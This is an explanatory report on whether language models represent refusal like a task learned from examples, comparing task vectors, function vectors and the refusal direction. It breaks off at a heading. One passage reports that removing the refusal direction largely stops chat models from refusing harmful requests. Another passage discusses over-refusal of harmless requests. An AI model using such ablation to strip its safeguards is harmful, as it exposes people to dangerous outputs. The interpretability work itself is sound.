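# Is refusal represented like a task learned from examples? Task vectors, function vectors and the refusal direction

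## Background: learning from examples, refusal and steering vectors

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", it continues with "slow", although the prompt never mentions opposites. Models trained further as assistants also refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Researchers can trace both behaviors to lists of numbers inside the model. They can copy one list while the model works through the opposites, put it back while the model processes a single new word, and get that word's opposite. Adding a different list makes a model refuse. The question here is whether a model stores and triggers refusal in the same way as a task it has just picked up from examples.

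If refusal works like a task learned from examples, then a few examples of safe behavior might yield a vector that makes an unprotected model safer without retraining. If it doesn't, much of what researchers know about such tasks has little bearing on safety.

### Inside the model

A model cuts its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, meaning a list of numbers. Each token's vector then passes through a stack of layers. A layer never starts afresh. It computes something and adds the result to the vector that came in. Leaving aside some rescaling, layer ℓ does this:

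h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + a(ℓ,1) + a(ℓ,2) + … + a(ℓ,J)

Here h is the running vector at one token, m is the output of a small network that works on that token alone, and each a is the output of one of the layer's J attention heads. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector, called the residual stream, as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. It holds hundreds of numbers in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones. The numbers at a given layer and token are called the activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

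Attention heads carry information between tokens. A head compares the current token with itself and every earlier token and gives each a weight, with the weights summing to 1. It uses these weights to average what the tokens hold, then adds a transformed version of that average to the current token's residual stream. One set of matrices in each head determines where information comes from, and another determines what the head copies and how it writes that to the residual stream (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

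In the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the last arrow starts with the same vector as any other arrow. To produce "slow" from it, attention heads have to bring over the word "fast" and some information about the earlier pairs. The information about the pairs might be a compact summary of the rule, but the architecture doesn't require one. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) points out that the demonstrations stay accessible at every layer, so a model could in principle match the new word against the earlier pairs directly, without forming a separate representation of the task.

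### Learning from the prompt and learning in the weights

The pairs in the prompt are demonstrations, which are example inputs with their answers. Learning a task from them is called in-context learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3, compared "few-shot" prompts, typically with 10 to 100 demonstrations, with "one-shot" prompts, which have one, and "zero-shot" prompts, which have only an instruction. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same in all three cases. Without the demonstrations, nothing would lead the model to produce opposites.

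Refusal, by contrast, comes mainly from the further training that turns a base model into a chat model. A developer first trains the base model to predict text, then changes its weights through further training so that it follows instructions and declines harmful ones. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this "in-weights" learning with in-context learning. Base models also refuse some harmful requests, but less often, according to *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A chat model receives each request inside a template, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins.

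The prompt demonstrates the rule of opposites, whereas refusal is already there from training, but the two behaviors could still share a format in the activations. A model knows plenty of antonyms before it sees any demonstrations. The two pairs in the prompt can hardly have taught it that "slow" is the opposite of "fast"; they select which of its many abilities to use. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) make a similar point in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* about the vectors they extract, which trigger a procedure but do not carry it out. A harmful request could likewise trigger a procedure that training left in the weights.

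In this report, "refusal" means declining a request on safety grounds. Models also decline questions because they lack the knowledge to answer, a behavior that *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares with safety refusal. The guidelines in *WildGuard* (2024), a project on moderation tools, count a reply as a refusal if it says a flat "no", steers the user elsewhere, or helps with only part of the request. They do not count a reply that opens with an apology and then gives the dangerous instructions anyway.

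### Adding a vector

A steering vector is any vector that someone adds to a model's activations to change its behavior. The addition itself, injection, takes one line:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation at some layer and token, v is the steering vector and α is a coefficient that sets its strength. If h is (2, 1), v is (0, 4) and α is 0.5, the new activation is (2, 3). The model's weights stay the same, and the later layers process the new activation just as they would if an earlier layer had produced it.

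The formula leaves several choices to the experimenter, including the size of α. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) notes that too large an α can make the model's text incoherent and too small a one may do nothing. The experimenter must also choose a layer, and whether to inject the vector at the last token of the prompt or at every token. Some methods replace the activation with the vector instead of adding the vector to it. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) covers both cases with one formula, which multiplies the old activation by 1 to keep it or by 0 to replace it.

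The vectors are computed in different ways. A task vector is the activation at the last prompt token after a set of demonstrations. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads, chosen for their effect on a task. An in-context vector is the main direction of difference between activations on unwanted and wanted examples. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) introduced the refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Each of these prompts is a single request without demonstrations.

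The shared form h ← h + αv is weak evidence that these are alike, because the residual stream is a running sum and any vector can be added to it.

A common way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point the same way and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 0 between (3, 4) and (−4, 3), because they are perpendicular. It is 1 between (3, 4) and (6, 8), because doubling a vector doesn't change its direction.

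Two vectors can be far more similar than chance would predict even when the angle between them is large. A cosine of 0.2 means an angle of about 78 degrees, but two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common size for a mid-sized model, typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.2 would be far above chance. Activations are not random directions, however, and some overlap may reflect only what all of a model's activations have in common. A low cosine also doesn't prove that two vectors have different effects. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) cites earlier work by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all produced the same behavior. Cosines are therefore only suggestive evidence, and need support from experiments on behavior and on the model's components.

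### Refusing everything and refusing what is harmful

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, print two replies from the same small chat model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Asked for text that viciously bullies a child, the model declines. Asked to compare nuclear fission with nuclear fusion, it also declines, but only because the prompt contains an instruction to refuse all requests. The wording of the two refusals is similar. The rules behind them are not:

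- Blanket refusal: for every request x, decline.
- Conditional refusal: if x is harmful, decline; otherwise, answer x.

Safety training aims at conditional refusal, in which a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones. A model that refused everything would be safe but useless. A model can also fail less completely by refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal.

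The distinction between conditional and blanket refusal matters even more when comparing refusal with tasks. "Give the opposite" is a function of its input, since "hot" yields "cold" and "big" yields "small". Conditional refusal is also a function of its input, because the right response depends on something the model has to establish about the request. Blanket refusal ignores the input, and a vector that produces it may only make "I'm sorry" the most likely opening words. A definition of "task" broad enough to include that would include any habit of speech.

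One reply is that the model may judge harm in one part and decline in another, with the vector corresponding only to declining. A vector that causes blanket refusal would then be a real part of the mechanism, one the model normally activates only after it has detected harm. This may well be right, but the vector would then stand for one step of the rule, whereas the vector for opposites stands in for everything the demonstrations conveyed, so the two would still differ in kind.

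Demonstrations can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a prompt contains five harmful requests, each followed by "I can't help with that." These examples fit "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse everything" equally well, so a vector from that prompt could encode either rule. Only a prompt that also includes harmless requests with proper answers can distinguish the two. Such a prompt is unlike those for the usual tasks, though. Hendel and colleagues used only tasks with one-token answers, such as a capital city or a plural, whereas the proper answers to harmless requests can be a recipe, a poem or a page of code, and have no common form.

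### Five tests

The claim that a model represents refusal like an in-context task is vague as it stands. It becomes checkable once it is broken into things that hold for an in-context task and ought to hold for refusal too:

1. Researchers can extract a vector from demonstrations of refusal.
2. Injecting that vector makes the model refuse when the prompt contains no demonstrations.
3. With the vector in place, the model still answers harmless requests.
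4. The vector works through the same model components as the vectors for other tasks.
5. The vector keeps working across prompts and across models.

The first test is easy to pass, because any prompt produces an activation that can be saved. It is informative only when combined with the second, which mirrors what Hendel and colleagues did with ordinary tasks. They took a vector from a prompt with demonstrations and put it into a run without them. A chat model already refuses most harmful requests, so a high refusal rate after injection means little without the rate before injection. A vector's effect is easier to see in a base model or a chat model with weak safeguards. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer.

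A vector that makes the model refuse every request would score perfectly on that measure, so the third test must also measure the refusal rate on harmless requests. Without that second rate, an experiment can't distinguish a model that refuses only harmful requests from one that refuses everything. If the starting model is a chat model and it still separates harmful from harmless requests with the vector added, that ability may come from its earlier training rather than from the vector.

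The fourth test is the hardest to pass by accident. Two interventions can lead to the same behavior by separate routes, and Bigelow and colleagues offer a theory of how. They treat a model as if it assigned a probability to each "concept" that might govern its output, such as a particular persona, and they write the odds for a concept as a sum:

log odds after the prompt = log odds before the prompt + weight of evidence in the prompt

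In their account, demonstrations add evidence, while a steering vector changes the prior odds, meaning the odds before any evidence. Enough of either produces the same behavior, so behavior alone cannot show whether the evidence or the prior odds changed. Finding out whether refusal and the opposites task share machinery therefore requires examining the model's internal components. Todd and colleagues trace many in-context tasks to a small set of attention heads, so one can test whether those heads also carry refusal.

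The fifth test, stability across prompts and models, should compare refusal vectors with vectors for ordinary tasks rather than require perfect stability. Todd and colleagues ask whether their function vectors still work in prompts that look nothing like the ones they came from, and the same question applies to refusal when the wording, format or language changes. Stability across models means that the same method should work on each model, since a vector from one model does not in general fit another with a residual stream of a different size. If vectors for opposites or capital cities also fail on some prompts and some models, then occasional failures of a refusal vector don't show that it is a different kind of thing. A difference in the pattern of failures would be evidence, with refusal vectors working where ordinary task vectors fail, or the reverse.

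## How a task is extracted from demonstrations and injected as a vector

In late 2023, three groups each published a method for turning demonstrations into a vector, using small tasks such as opposites, plurals and capital cities. The methods save different things from the model and put them back in different places, so a result for one kind of vector may not hold for the others.

### Task vectors

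Hendel and colleagues treat in-context learning as two steps. The model compresses the demonstrations S into a vector θ, then applies the rule that θ encodes to the new input x, which they call the query:

θ = A(S)

answer = f(x; θ)

An ordinary run can't show whether this happens, because the last token has access to both the query and the demonstrations at every layer. So they force the two steps apart:

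1. Write a prompt with demonstrations that ends in a dummy query, such as "hot → cold, big → small, wet →".
2. Run the model and save the activation at the last arrow after some layer L. This is the task vector.
3. Start a new run on the real query alone, "fast →".
4. At layer L, replace the activation at the arrow with the saved vector, and let the remaining layers finish.

If the model now answers "slow", it can't have compared "fast" with the earlier pairs, because this run contains none. The answer can't be in the saved vector either, because the model produced the vector while working on "wet". Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking the last token's attention to the query instead of using a dummy query, but that worked poorly. They chose L by testing different layers on a separate set of examples and keeping the best, which was somewhere in the middle of the model.

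They ran this on 18 tasks and seven models from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. On average the vector kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the same model reached with demonstrations. With neither demonstrations nor vector, accuracy was only 10 to 20%. The averages hide a wide spread, as some of the results for LLaMA 13B show:

| Task | No demonstrations | Task vector | Demonstrations |
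|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Antonyms | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| Last item of a list | 7% | 70% | 92% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Previous letter | 5% | 34% | 50% |

Naming the previous letter of the alphabet is hard for the model even with demonstrations. But on the tasks with French words and the last item of a list, using the vector is only about three quarters as accurate as using demonstrations.

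In a stricter test, Hendel and colleagues left demonstrations of one task in the prompt and injected the vector of another. With examples of the past tense in the prompt and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With examples of "give the last item" and a vector for "give the first", it gave the first item 78% of the time. The output mostly matched the vector's task, even though the layers above L could still have drawn on the demonstrations.

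The method still works on newer models. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) repeated it on Gemma 3 and Qwen3 in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*. On 12 of 14 simple tasks in Gemma 3, a vector taken after more demonstrations restored more of the model's performance on the task, and this improvement rose along with the gain from the demonstrations themselves.

### Function vectors

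Todd and colleagues started with something close to a task vector. They averaged the last-token activation over many antonym prompts and added the average to runs without demonstrations. Doing this at layer 12 of 28 in GPT-J produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. Because an activation holds a lot besides the task, they then looked for the components that carry the task. They considered only attention heads, because heads move information from the demonstrations to the last token.

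For each head they take the average output at the last token over the prompts that demonstrate a task t:

ā(t) = mean of a(p) over all prompts p for task t

Then they break the task by shuffling the answers: "hot → small, big → cold, fast →". The prompt still looks like a list of word pairs, but it no longer shows a rule, and the probability of "slow" falls. While the model processes this broken prompt, they replace the output of one head with its average from the intact prompts and see how much of that probability comes back. The gain is the head's causal indirect effect:

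CIE = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head's output set to ā(t)) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

They average this score over prompts and tasks, keep the heads with the highest averages, and add up what those heads write:

v(t) = sum of ā(t) over the chosen heads

Suppose a model has three heads and a residual stream of only two numbers, and that with shuffled demonstrations it gives "slow" a probability of 0.10. Repairing one head at a time might give these invented results:

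| Head | Average output ā | P("slow") after repair | CIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| B | (5, −3) | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| C | (−1, 3) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Keeping the best two heads gives v = (2, 1) + (−1, 3) = (1, 4). This sum excludes head B because its output barely contributes to the answer, even though its vector is the longest of the three.

In the real experiment, Todd and colleagues used the same heads for every task, and only the heads' average outputs differed. They kept 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. They injected the sum of these averages about a third of the way up each model, at layer 9 in GPT-J and layer 26 in Llama 2 70B.

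They built more than 40 tasks and concentrated on six. On queries without demonstrations, the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. Adding GPT-J's average activation instead of the vector built from selected heads gave only 9.5%, so the selection matters a great deal. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J scored 46.1% with the vector and Llama 2 70B scored 74.2%. All these tests used only queries that the model had answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so the percentages measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers and aren't directly comparable with Hendel and colleagues' figures.

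The later layers must compute something with the antonym vector, so it does more than make certain words more likely. A fixed shift in the query's meaning can't produce antonyms, because the relation runs both ways. If adding a vector v to the representation of "big" gave "small", and adding it to "small" gave "big", then adding it twice would change nothing, so v would have to be zero. A role for the later layers also fits the finding that injection near the top of the model, where few layers remain, has almost no effect.

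Todd and colleagues also tested whether function vectors work simply by making certain words more likely. They converted each vector into probabilities over the vocabulary, as if it were a final activation, and then built a substitute vector that favored the same top 100 words to the same degree. The substitute got 5% right on antonyms, against 48% for the original, and 58% on capital cities, against 83%. Matching all 50,000 tokens raised the antonym score to 40%, but a substitute that matches the original so completely can differ from it very little. So the capital-city vector may work partly by favoring the names of capitals, while the antonym vector does something else. The same test on a refusal vector would show how much of its effect comes from making "sorry" a likely next word.

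A head's average output also includes output that doesn't depend on the task. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes a variant that predicts each head's usual output and injects only the deviation from it. This makes the method more like a contrast between prompts.

### In-context vectors

Sheng Liu and colleagues (2023) started from pairs of texts, an unwanted one and a wanted one, such as a rude sentence and a polite rewrite. The model processes each text separately. For each pair i, subtracting the last-token activation of the unwanted text from that of the wanted one gives a difference:

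d(i) = h(wanted text i) − h(unwanted text i)

The in-context vector is the first principal component of these differences, the unit vector v that makes the following sum as large as possible:

(v · d(1))² + (v · d(2))² + … + (v · d(k))²

Suppose three pairs have the differences (3, 1), (3, −1) and (4, 0). Their squared dot products with the direction (1, 0) sum to 9 + 9 + 16 = 34, compared with 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 for (0, 1). No direction has a higher sum than (1, 0), which is the change that all three rewrites share. The direction (−1, 0) also gives 34 because squaring removes the sign, so the experimenter has to pick the one that points from unwanted to wanted. Liu and colleagues add the vector at every layer and every token, then rescale each activation to its original length.

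Despite the name, making an in-context vector involves little in-context learning. The experimenter supplies the contrast by subtracting, and the model never processes a list of demonstrations from which it could infer a rule. An in-context vector is therefore more similar to the refusal direction than a task vector or a function vector is, and a "safety vector" made this way would be weak evidence that refusal works like a task learned from a prompt.

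### Why demonstrations collapse into a vector

The 2023 experiments established that the vectors work. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) points out that those experiments did not explain why training would produce such a mechanism.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an injected task vector acts as a single demonstration, which the model has blended from the original ones. They call this the linear combination conjecture. They derive it for a simplified transformer with linear attention, in which every task is a matrix that turns an input x into an output y, and every demonstration consists of x, an arrow and y. In a trained solution, the first layer writes two weighted sums to the arrow's position:

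blended input = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

blended output = β₁y₁ + β₂y₂ + … + βₙyₙ

The weights β are the same in both lines. Roughly, "hot → cold" and "big → small" become one pair, with a mixture of "hot" and "big" on the left and a mixture of "cold" and "small" on the right. When an experimenter moves this vector into a new prompt, the later layers process it like a single demonstration. In the simplified model, a task vector performed about as well as one demonstration.

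Dong and colleagues propose that the blends form because they work as backup copies. The blends don't reduce the simplified model's errors when prompts are complete, but they help when training randomly deletes tokens, because a blend preserves some information about the missing demonstrations. The researchers speculate that other disturbances in the training of real models have the same effect. They have more direct evidence from a LLaMA model, in which the last arrow draws broadly on the demonstrated answers just before the layer where injection works best.

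Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested the additive idea on function vectors, mostly in the small model Gemma 2 2B. For each demonstration, they restricted attention so that the last token could draw only on that demonstration and the query, and extracted a function vector. They then found the weighted sum of these vectors closest to the function vector from the full prompt. The two matched closely, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, and injecting the weighted sum recovered most of the full-prompt vector's effect.

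The weights depend on how informative each demonstration is. A capitalized word paired with itself fits both "capitalize" and "copy", whereas a lowercase word paired with its capitalized form fits only "capitalize". In past-tense prompts where three of the ten examples were unambiguous, those three received 32% of the relevant heads' attention when the researchers kept the demonstrations from exchanging information, and 61% when the researchers allowed it. The model therefore computes a weighted sum of one contribution per demonstration, rather than a plain average.

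Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a model will encode a task in a single clean vector. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on artificial problems such as linear regression, where each prompt has its own hidden weights. Task vectors emerged only with some input formats, and they were often weak. In one three-layer model, predictions from the vector had a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random guessing. Predictions from the demonstrations themselves were more accurate. Deeper models seemed to spread the information over several layers. Adding a training objective that rewarded the model for solving problems from the vector alone made the vectors much stronger.

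Working vectors also appear only at certain tokens. Li and colleagues used prompts with "Q:" and "A:" lines and found that the activation at the colon just before an answer restores the task, while activations at most other formatting tokens do so poorly or not at all. Yet a simple classifier could identify the task from the activation at almost any of those tokens. Similarly, an activation may contain information about a request's harmfulness without providing a vector that makes the model act on that information.

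Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) divided the process further in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a small number of more interpretable parts called features. In Gemma 1 2B they found task-detection features, which activate where a demonstration has just completed a task, and task-execution features, which activate mostly at the arrows, just before an answer. Injecting an execution feature could partly replace a whole task vector. Switching off detection features also switched off the execution features that depended on them.

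This partly resembles the proposal that one part of a chat model detects harm and another produces the refusal. The difference is that the detection features here identify which task the demonstrations show, while refusal requires detecting something about the new request itself.

### What a single vector fails to express

If a task vector is one blended demonstration, there should be rules it can't convey. In the simplified transformer, a single demonstration with input a and output b gives this prediction for a new input x:

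prediction = b × (a · x)

The product a · x is a single number, so every prediction is a multiple of b and the map has rank one. With several demonstrations, the model adds several of these terms, so its predictions can point in many directions.

To find tasks that need more than a rank-one map, Dong and colleagues chose tasks that run both ways, such as "switch the case", which turns "a" into "A" and "B" into "b". A rank-one map's outputs all lie on one line, so if it turns x into y and y back into x, both must lie on that line. There the map can only multiply by a fixed number, and doing so twice must restore the original, so the number is 1 or −1. The only two-way rules a rank-one map can carry out are therefore "copy" (y = x) and "negate" (y = −x).

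Experiments on LLaMA 7B matched this well. The task vector for turning lowercase letters into capitals scored 91%, and the one for the reverse scored 99%. When the demonstrations mixed both directions, the vector scored only 55%, although the demonstrations still scored 100%. The vector could still produce the right letter, but its choice of case was close to chance. For switching verbs between the present tense and the "-ing" form, the vector scored 41% and the demonstrations 80%. For copying and antonyms, the two exceptions the theory allows, the vector still scored 98% and 73%.

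Demonstrations alone got only 52% on the task that mixed present-to-past and past-to-present conversion, so the vector's 33% there is weak evidence against it. Real transformers are far from linear, so the mathematics can suggest where to look for failures but can't prove that they must occur. Replacing the activations at all the arrows of a four-example prompt, each with its own task vector, raised accuracy on two-way tasks in LLaMA 13B from 67.2% to 72.5%. Replacing only the last arrow gave 70.4%. The gain from replacing all the arrows is small, and some gain would be expected from the extra blended demonstrations.

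Other failures are harder to explain. Vectors worked poorly on two of the 14 tasks of Li and colleagues, which were counting the colors and counting the fruits in a list of three words. Even after 32 demonstrations, the vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy that the demonstrations gave. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) compared finding the negating word in a sentence with finding the part of the sentence that it negates. For the negating word, vectors worked on about 90% of the sentences that GPT-J could handle with demonstrations, and on about 80% for Qwen3-4B. For the negated part, they worked on between none and half, depending on the model and the answer format. In both studies, vectors were least effective on tasks where the model has to work something out about the particular input.

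Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* that the problem lies in how researchers obtain the vector. They inject an arbitrary vector, without demonstrations, and adjust it by gradient descent until the model gives the right answers. When injected at the last token in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, these learned vectors reached 83.5% accuracy across seven datasets. Extracted task vectors and function vectors both stayed below 38%, and demonstrations gave slightly less than 80%.

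Some of those datasets require a judgment about the input. With a single learned vector at its first layer, the model correctly labeled movie reviews as positive or negative 92.9% of the time. The vector was the same in every run, so the difference between the answers had to come from the review and the model's weights. One vector can evidently trigger a rule that depends on the input. It is less clear whether averaging over demonstrations can produce such a vector.

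### "Refuse if harmful" as a task

It seems a rank-one map could handle conditional refusal if not for the blending. The output varies along one line, from declining to answering, and depends on the input only through how harmful it is. A map that measures harm and pushes toward refusal in proportion is rank one. A small calculation in the linear model shows how the blending causes a problem.

We can describe each request by two invented numbers, the first for what all requests have in common and the second for harm. A harmful request is (3, 1) and a harmless one is (3, −1). The response is +1 for declining and −1 for answering. Each demonstration contributes its response multiplied by the dot product of its request and the new request. If these contributions add up to a positive number, the model leans toward declining.

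| Demonstrations | Total for a new harmful request | Total for a new harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful request, declined | 10 | 8 |
| That one plus a harmless request, answered | 2 | −2 |
| Both, blended with equal weights | 0 | 0 |
| Both, blended with ⅔ on the declined one | 3.1 | 2.9 |

If the only demonstration is a declined harmful request, the model leans toward declining everything, because harmful and harmless requests have so much in common. Adding an answered harmless request fixes this, as long as the two demonstrations stay separate. If they are blended with equal weights, declining and answering cancel out, and the vector has no effect. With unequal weights, the response with the larger weight applies to every request, so the model either refuses everything or answers everything.

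Subtracting the harmless demonstration would restore the condition. The blended request would be (0, 2) and the blended response 2, so the totals would become 4 and −4. But attention weights are never negative, and Dong and colleagues give no reason to think a model would subtract one class of demonstrations on its own, although earlier layers might change what each demonstration contributes. Experimenters can easily do the subtraction themselves, and they do so when they compute the refusal direction.

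The calculation doesn't account for a chat model's training, which has already taught it to separate harmful from harmless requests. If a function vector triggers a procedure that is already in the weights, a vector extracted from demonstrations of refusal might trigger "check for harm, then respond" without needing to contain the condition itself. The learned vectors for movie reviews show that something like this is possible. A base model has probably learned a good deal about harm too, but its training has done less to connect that knowledge to refusing.

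The rule might be assembled by adding a vector for judging harm to a vector for declining. Todd and colleagues tried similar arithmetic on list tasks. They added the vector for "copy the last item" to the one for "give the capital of the first country", then subtracted the one for "copy the first item". When they injected the result, GPT-J named the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a vector extracted from demonstrations of that exact task and 32% for the demonstrations themselves. The same arithmetic worked only 7% of the time for giving the antonym of the last word. A combined vector can therefore sometimes work better than one extracted from the whole task, but there is no reason to count on this for refusal.

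*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) comes closest to testing a yes-or-no rule. It trains two vectors to replace demonstrations in a model that answers questions about images. A "readout" vector helps produce the answer, and a "context" vector changes the activations of earlier tokens. With the readout vector alone, the model answered "yes" to 45% of the questions whose correct answer was "no". Adding the context vector cut this to 26%, while accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "yes" stayed near 80%. The context vector also made the answers depend more on the image. If refusal behaves similarly, a vector injected only at the last token will also push harmless requests toward refusal, and making it selective will require changing how the model processes the request before it starts to answer.

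## How the refusal direction is found by contrasting prompts

To compute the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues started from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The harmful requests came from collections built to test safety, and included requests for a phishing scam and a virus that destroys data. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions, such as writing a Memorial Day speech or describing two benefits of going to college.

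### From two sets of prompts to one vector

In a chat model's template, a few fixed tokens stand between the end of the request and the start of the reply. At these tokens the model has already processed the whole request and is about to answer, so Arditi and colleagues looked there for signs of how it would respond. They recorded the activation h at each of these tokens i and each layer ℓ, and took the difference in means:

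r(ℓ, i) = mean of h(ℓ, i) over harmful requests − mean of h(ℓ, i) over harmless requests

Averaging removes most of what is specific to a single request, and subtracting cancels what the two sets have in common, such as the template. The resulting vector r contains every systematic difference between the sets. Adding r to the average harmless activation gives exactly the average harmful activation, so 1 is a natural value for the coefficient α.

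Each combination of layer and token gives its own vector. A model with 32 layers and five template tokens has 160 candidates, and Arditi and colleagues chose among them with another 32 requests of each kind. To save time, they scored candidates without generating whole replies. They added up the probabilities of the tokens that usually open a refusal in the model at hand, such as the "I" of "I cannot", and converted the total P into log odds:

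refusal score = log(P / (1 − P))

A score above zero means that the model is more likely than not to open with one of those tokens. A candidate qualified only if adding it raised the average score on harmless requests above zero and removing it left the model's predictions on those requests almost unchanged. The researchers also excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might do little more than make the model output the word "I". From the remaining candidates, they chose the one whose removal lowered the score on harmful requests the most. They therefore selected the refusal direction for how well it controls refusal, just as Hendel and colleagues chose the layer at which their task vectors worked best.

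In nine of the 13 models, the selected vector came from the last token of the prompt. Its layer ranged from about a quarter to about three quarters of the way up the model. The selected vectors also differed greatly in how strongly they induced refusal. Adding the vector brought the average score on harmless requests to 7.7 in Llama 3 8B, or odds of more than 2,000 to 1 in favor of a refusal. In Llama 3 70B, the score reached only 0.13, barely better than even odds.

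One weakness of the method is that it judges whether a response is a refusal by its opening words. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) notes that "I can do that!" would count as a refusal and "Here's why I cannot help" would not. It instead chooses the vector by comparing activations. Adding the vector should make activations on harmless requests point the same way as those on harmful requests, and removing it should make activations on harmful requests resemble those on harmless ones. On eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, this worked about as well as checking the opening words, so the method doesn't depend on the word "I". But a vector can score well by reproducing any difference between harmful and harmless requests, so this criterion can't separate refusal from harm.

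### Adding the vector and taking it away

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, which the models normally answer. When they added the vector at every token, in the layer it came from, the models refused harmless instructions too. Asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide this information because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

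The rise in refusals is easy to attribute to the vector, since chat models seldom refuse harmless requests without it. The vector makes models refuse indiscriminately, which is expected because the search accepted only vectors that made models refuse harmless requests.

This is consistent with the earlier calculation in the linear model, where subtracting the harmless case restored the condition "refuse if harmful". Using the same invented numbers, a harmful request is (3, 1) and a harmless one is (3, −1), so the difference r is (0, 2). The dot product with r is 2 for the harmful request and −2 for the harmless one, so a model that computes this product can tell them apart. But adding r to the harmless request gives (3, 1), the same as the harmful one. The direction distinguishes requests when the model measures where each lies along it, and injection overrides that measurement. Injecting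 a refusal vector therefore tests whether the model declines once it is in the state that harmful requests normally produce, but can't test how the model gets into that state.

Arditi and colleagues also ran the opposite test, preventing the models from representing the direction at all. The models then largely stopped refusing harmful requests, while their scores on most tests of general ability hardly changed. The researchers concluded from the two tests that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

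Necessity here means that refusal depends on something along this direction, but it doesn't establish what that something is. If a model first recognizes harm and then declines because of it, losing either step would stop refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the "refusal direction" might represent "harm" or "danger", or might have no simple meaning.

### What the contrast mixes

The two sets of prompts differ in more than whether the model refuses. One set is about crime and the other about grammar, college and speeches. The model presumably also registers one set as harmful, whatever it then does about it. The table uses invented numbers for three properties that an activation might represent:

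| Request | Sounds like crime | Judged harmful | About to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless, answered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, answered | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless, refused | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is over-refusal, such as when a model won't explain how to "kill" a frozen program. Subtracting the second row from the first gives (1, 1, 1), an equal mixture of all three properties, and adding more prompts of the same two kinds would not change that. Subtracting the third row from the first gives (0, 0, 1), which is refusal alone. Separating the properties therefore requires cases where the model mistakenly answers harmful requests or refuses harmless ones.

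Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied cases where the model mistakenly answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. They averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and, separately, for answered harmless ones, then checked which average each mistaken case was closer to. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the average for refused harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template's closing tokens, they were closer to the average for answered harmless requests. Refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. So the activations group by harm at the end of the request and by the coming response at the end of the prompt.

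This suggests that most of Arditi and colleagues' vectors, which come from the last token of the prompt, have more to do with refusing than with harm. This is only a tendency, because the averages at that token still contrast harmful requests with harmless ones, and some information about harm may well persist there.

### Judging harm and declining

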